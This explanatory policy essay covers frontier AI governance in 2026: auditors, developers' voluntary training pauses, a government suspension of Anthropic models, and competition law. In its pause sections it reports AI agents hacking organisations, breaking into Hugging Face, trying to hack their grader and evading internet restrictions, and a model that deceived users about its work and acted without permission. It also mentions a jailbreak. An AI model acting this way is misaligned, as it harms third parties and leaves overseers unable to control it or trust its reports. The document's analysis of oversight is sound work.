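Governments would depend less on companies if they employed more people who understood frontier models. The British and American testers who examined K3 show that governments can hire such people. But in a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel points out that agencies struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. Borrowing staff from industry brings in expertise quickly but creates the same conflicts of interest as other moves between industry and government. Advisory councils could also provide expertise, but someone still has to choose their members.

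Higher public salaries would be cheap compared with most AI spending. Paying fifty specialists $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, less than half of what Leading the Future spent on the midterms. The specialists would still need legal access to the companies' models and records, because their expertise would be of little use if they could examine only what the companies chose to publish.

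Independent funding could help academics and advocacy groups in a similar way. Birhane's laboratory is funded by foundations, so it doesn't depend on the companies it criticises, though foundations have their own views. Lobbying disclosure would cost even less, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do enough. One thought the most important moment came before anyone had drafted a bill, so inviting other groups to comment on a finished text may come too late.

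Licensed private auditors could provide expertise that the government would otherwise have to hire, but companies can capture auditors as well, most easily if they choose and pay them. Auditors and developers also go to the same events and may come to think alike. Wei and colleagues warn of this, citing the financial industry before the 2008 crash. Stationing auditors inside the companies, as Newsom's order contemplates, would give the auditors better information but also more chances to befriend the people they inspect.

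A regulator could reduce the financial pressure by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the auditors itself. A developer then couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Rotating auditors every few years would limit friendships, but new auditors would know less about each company's systems. SB 813 and AB 1405 create a supply of auditors and some rules for them, but a legislature would still have to make the audits compulsory and write the standard developers must meet.

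## Developers that held back their own models in 2026

A developer can hold back a model without an auditor or regulator, because it decides what to train and when to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed work several times in 2026, mostly after their own systems had done things nobody asked for. They could wait longer when they were further ahead of their competitors.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

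In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards for more capable models were not ready. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

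Anthropic's new policy lets it continue development when a competitor is close behind, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. The policy has a reasonable argument behind it. If Anthropic stopped while an equally advanced competitor carried on, the competitor would build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to withdraw its earlier promise to stop, and any rule a company makes for itself has the same weakness.

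In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that people might lose control of AI systems that can build their own successors. The company thought slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the programmer who blogs at Tech Trenches recalls dismissing Anthropic's offer to slow down at the time as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because it applied only if every competitor slowed down too.

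Anthropic held back its best model for several months in 2026. In April it announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public and would first give it to selected organisations that defend computer systems, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (2026). Yellow's *Anthropic’s Mythos Successor Is Ready, But Washington Still Holds The Switch* reports that about 50 partners used early versions to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with heavy safeguards, to everyone and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for partners.

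Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He cited the delay again when Nathan Calvin listed the dropped promise among his reasons to doubt the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that the choices on Amodei's list involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

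### Training pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. They also tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the damage was small only because the agents were not capable of more. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet. That forecast is one executive's guess, but he was right that the problem went beyond OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists other cases companies disclosed that summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model had hacked another company, and Google's Gemini had got into three.

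On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, it used the time to secure its research systems, test them with simulated attacks and monitor more of what its models did. OpenAI cited the break-in and an early finding that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, although smaller ones continued. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," it wrote, in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

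Anthropic disclosed similar pauses two weeks after OpenAI did. It had stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of that training had resumed by the time Anthropic published its post.

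Both companies stopped the activities that had gone wrong and restarted them once they were satisfied with their own repairs. The pauses may well have prevented further break-ins, but they hardly slowed the development of frontier models. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

In late September another OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and within days it cancelled the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users what it had done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned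 to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI sacrificed less than it might seem by not releasing the model. Altman said on television that the decision was a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold the model back. It also hopes to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6.

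### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the delay as a voluntary first step towards the legislation he wants. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would last at least six weeks, or longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

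Anthropic planned to use the delay to protect its model weights and improve its models' behaviour. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

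Anthropic's second measure is to wait 14 days after it finishes training a frontier model before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 10% faster (an invented figure), the company loses about a day and a half of progress. By the same calculation, a 60-to-90-day wait would set it back six to nine days, but the effect could be larger. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, roughly one every month or two. At that rate, a newer model would often be finished before the wait for the last one ended, so researchers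 would always be working with an older model.

Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Some work is hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research, but it also makes the model more useful.

| Restraint | What stopped | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
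| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | February to June | That the public had no access |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | Only what OpenAI reported |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for most of the training | Only what Anthropic reported |
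| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Only what OpenAI reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | For good, in that form | That OpenAI did not release it |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | A statement in its prospectus |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Little, except for evaluators inside the company |

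The developer made the decision in every case. Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it has put off a training run. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. However, Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the blog accepts that some date did move. Securities law, which was not written to regulate AI, is therefore one of the few outside checks on the delay.

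### Faster progress despite the pauses

The restraints that are easiest to check do little to slow development, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in a report published on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had not released the models behind much of the acceleration.

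According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true acceleration factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and METR's estimate relies on benchmarks of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR was even less confident in attributing around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but it was sure that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

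If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-week delay doesn't bring it back to its old speed. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and worked at the new speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress in the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. The delay could make the next model safer, but the frontier would still advance much faster than it did in 2025.

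### How much delay a lead can pay for

Suppose developer B, working at its usual speed, needs four months to reach developer A's present level. If A stops for six weeks, or about 1.4 months, its four-month lead shrinks to 2.6 months. If B works 50% faster during the pause, it makes 2.1 months of progress and A's lead falls to 1.9 months. In general, a delay of d months reduces a lead of L months to L − s × d, where s is B's speed during the delay divided by its usual speed.

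Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The table applies the formula to leads in that range, assuming competitors don't speed up.

| Lead before the delay | After six weeks | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.6 months ahead | 4 months behind | 10 months behind |
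| 4 months | 2.6 months ahead | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
| 6 months | 4.6 months ahead | Level | 6 months behind |
| 12 months | 10.6 months ahead | 6 months ahead | Level |

The actual loss is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because a developer that postpones one training run can still improve its existing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while it was delaying pretraining. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although index funds had to buy them that day.

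The benefits Amodei hopes for would take much longer than six weeks. In his September essay, he wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability. By his estimate of the gaps between developers, Anthropic couldn't stop for a year without losing its lead over American competitors, and possibly over Chinese ones. A pause that long would need the competitors to join or a government to compel them.

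In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta can therefore be cautious about one of its own products and still refuse to match another company's pause. It mostly uses its own chips, so no cloud company could force it to stop. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Meta and others will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI can ignore Meta during a six-week delay but would have to worry about it during a long pause.

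Chinese developers are further behind but even less likely to join. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The reaction is unsurprising, since he paired the slowdown with tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and distillation. He reasons that a larger lead over China gives American companies time to be careful. On that view, the US government can use chip controls to give American developers more time even if it never persuades a Chinese company to cooperate.

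The lead may be smaller than Amodei thinks. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which would leave less room for delay than Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months. The two estimates may be compatible if Amodei is counting models that American companies have not released.

Some of Amodei's critics want a complete stop. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the concern about authoritarian states would disappear if every country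 joined a pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one then. Zvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build the technology safely.

### Employees and evaluators inside the companies

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter that summer in favour of pacing development at the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, and that some people in the industry thought it had caused the training pauses. The companies gave other reasons, mainly the break-ins, which would probably have led to some pauses anyway, though the letter may have made it easier for managers to announce them. OpenAI's employees had far more power in 2023, when they threatened to leave within days. Signing a letter is a smaller commitment, but it can bring together people from competing companies, each of which is reluctant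 to stop alone.

Outside evaluators could help with checking. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff can share information with the six as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

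Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners who follow established procedures. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish. Still, six people should be enough to find out whether a large training run has started. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on similar terms.

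METR's report on Anthropic's rate of progress came from a separate project, but it shows what such access can achieve, because METR published a finding that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the report harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other developers is a good reason for redaction, but it would also justify hiding almost anything important about how a developer speeds up its research.

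According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR can say so publicly, but it can't make Anthropic agree or act on it.

### The 18-day suspension and the White House accord

The US government can stop a model much faster than it can pass a law. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government suspended both worldwide with a directive under a 2018 national security statute. The administration said it acted because it had learned from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way to get Fable past its safeguards. Anthropic sent staff to Washington to negotiate, and the suspension of Fable lasted 18 days.

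Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud hosts, could have stopped serving Fable from its own machines, but customers could still have used the model elsewhere. It went to the government instead and, whatever it intended, set off a suspension that applied everywhere. The directive suspended use of the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Yellow reports an unconfirmed claim that a stronger model finished training during the suspension. Officials can now also influence releases without issuing another directive, because a developer that has seen one will take an informal request more seriously.

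The government has been much less willing to slow training. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. No court can enforce the accord. Amodei welcomed it but warned that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its commitments. The accord may still be useful, since breaking it could annoy a government that controls the companies' export licences and contracts. But that pressure works only if the president cares about the accord, and he has said he doesn't want a slowdown.

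### Coordination and competition law

Having few developers should make coordination easier, because two companies can settle terms in a meeting and then watch each other closely, which six hundred could not do. Altman discussed a voluntary pause with staff in September and wanted competitors to join, though he expected that agreement might be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also expressed support for Amodei's plan. The support from xAI's head, Elon Musk, was limited because he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could only withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

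With so few companies, each one that doesn't join a pause matters more. If OpenAI and Anthropic are equally advanced and only one pauses, the other takes the lead. Each might pause if it were sure the other had too. An evaluator working inside both companies could confirm that both had paused without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like a cartel. A safety motive may not be enough to defend it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that competition would lead to unsafe work. Having only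 a few leading developers makes an agreement more practical, but also more suspect, because it would cover most of the market.

Instead of making an agreement, each company can act alone and hope that the others follow. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the better model, should reciprocate by not releasing any new top models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released two new top models on 9 November.

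Developers take less legal risk by agreeing on safety standards than by agreeing on a schedule for training or releasing models, provided that competitors can meet the standards without the leading developers' permission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could publish tests for dangerous abilities or rules for securing model weights without much legal risk. If it also set a schedule for its members, they would probably need Congress to exempt them from competition law. Congress could also impose a waiting period on every developer, as Amodei proposes, in which case the companies would not need to agree among themselves.
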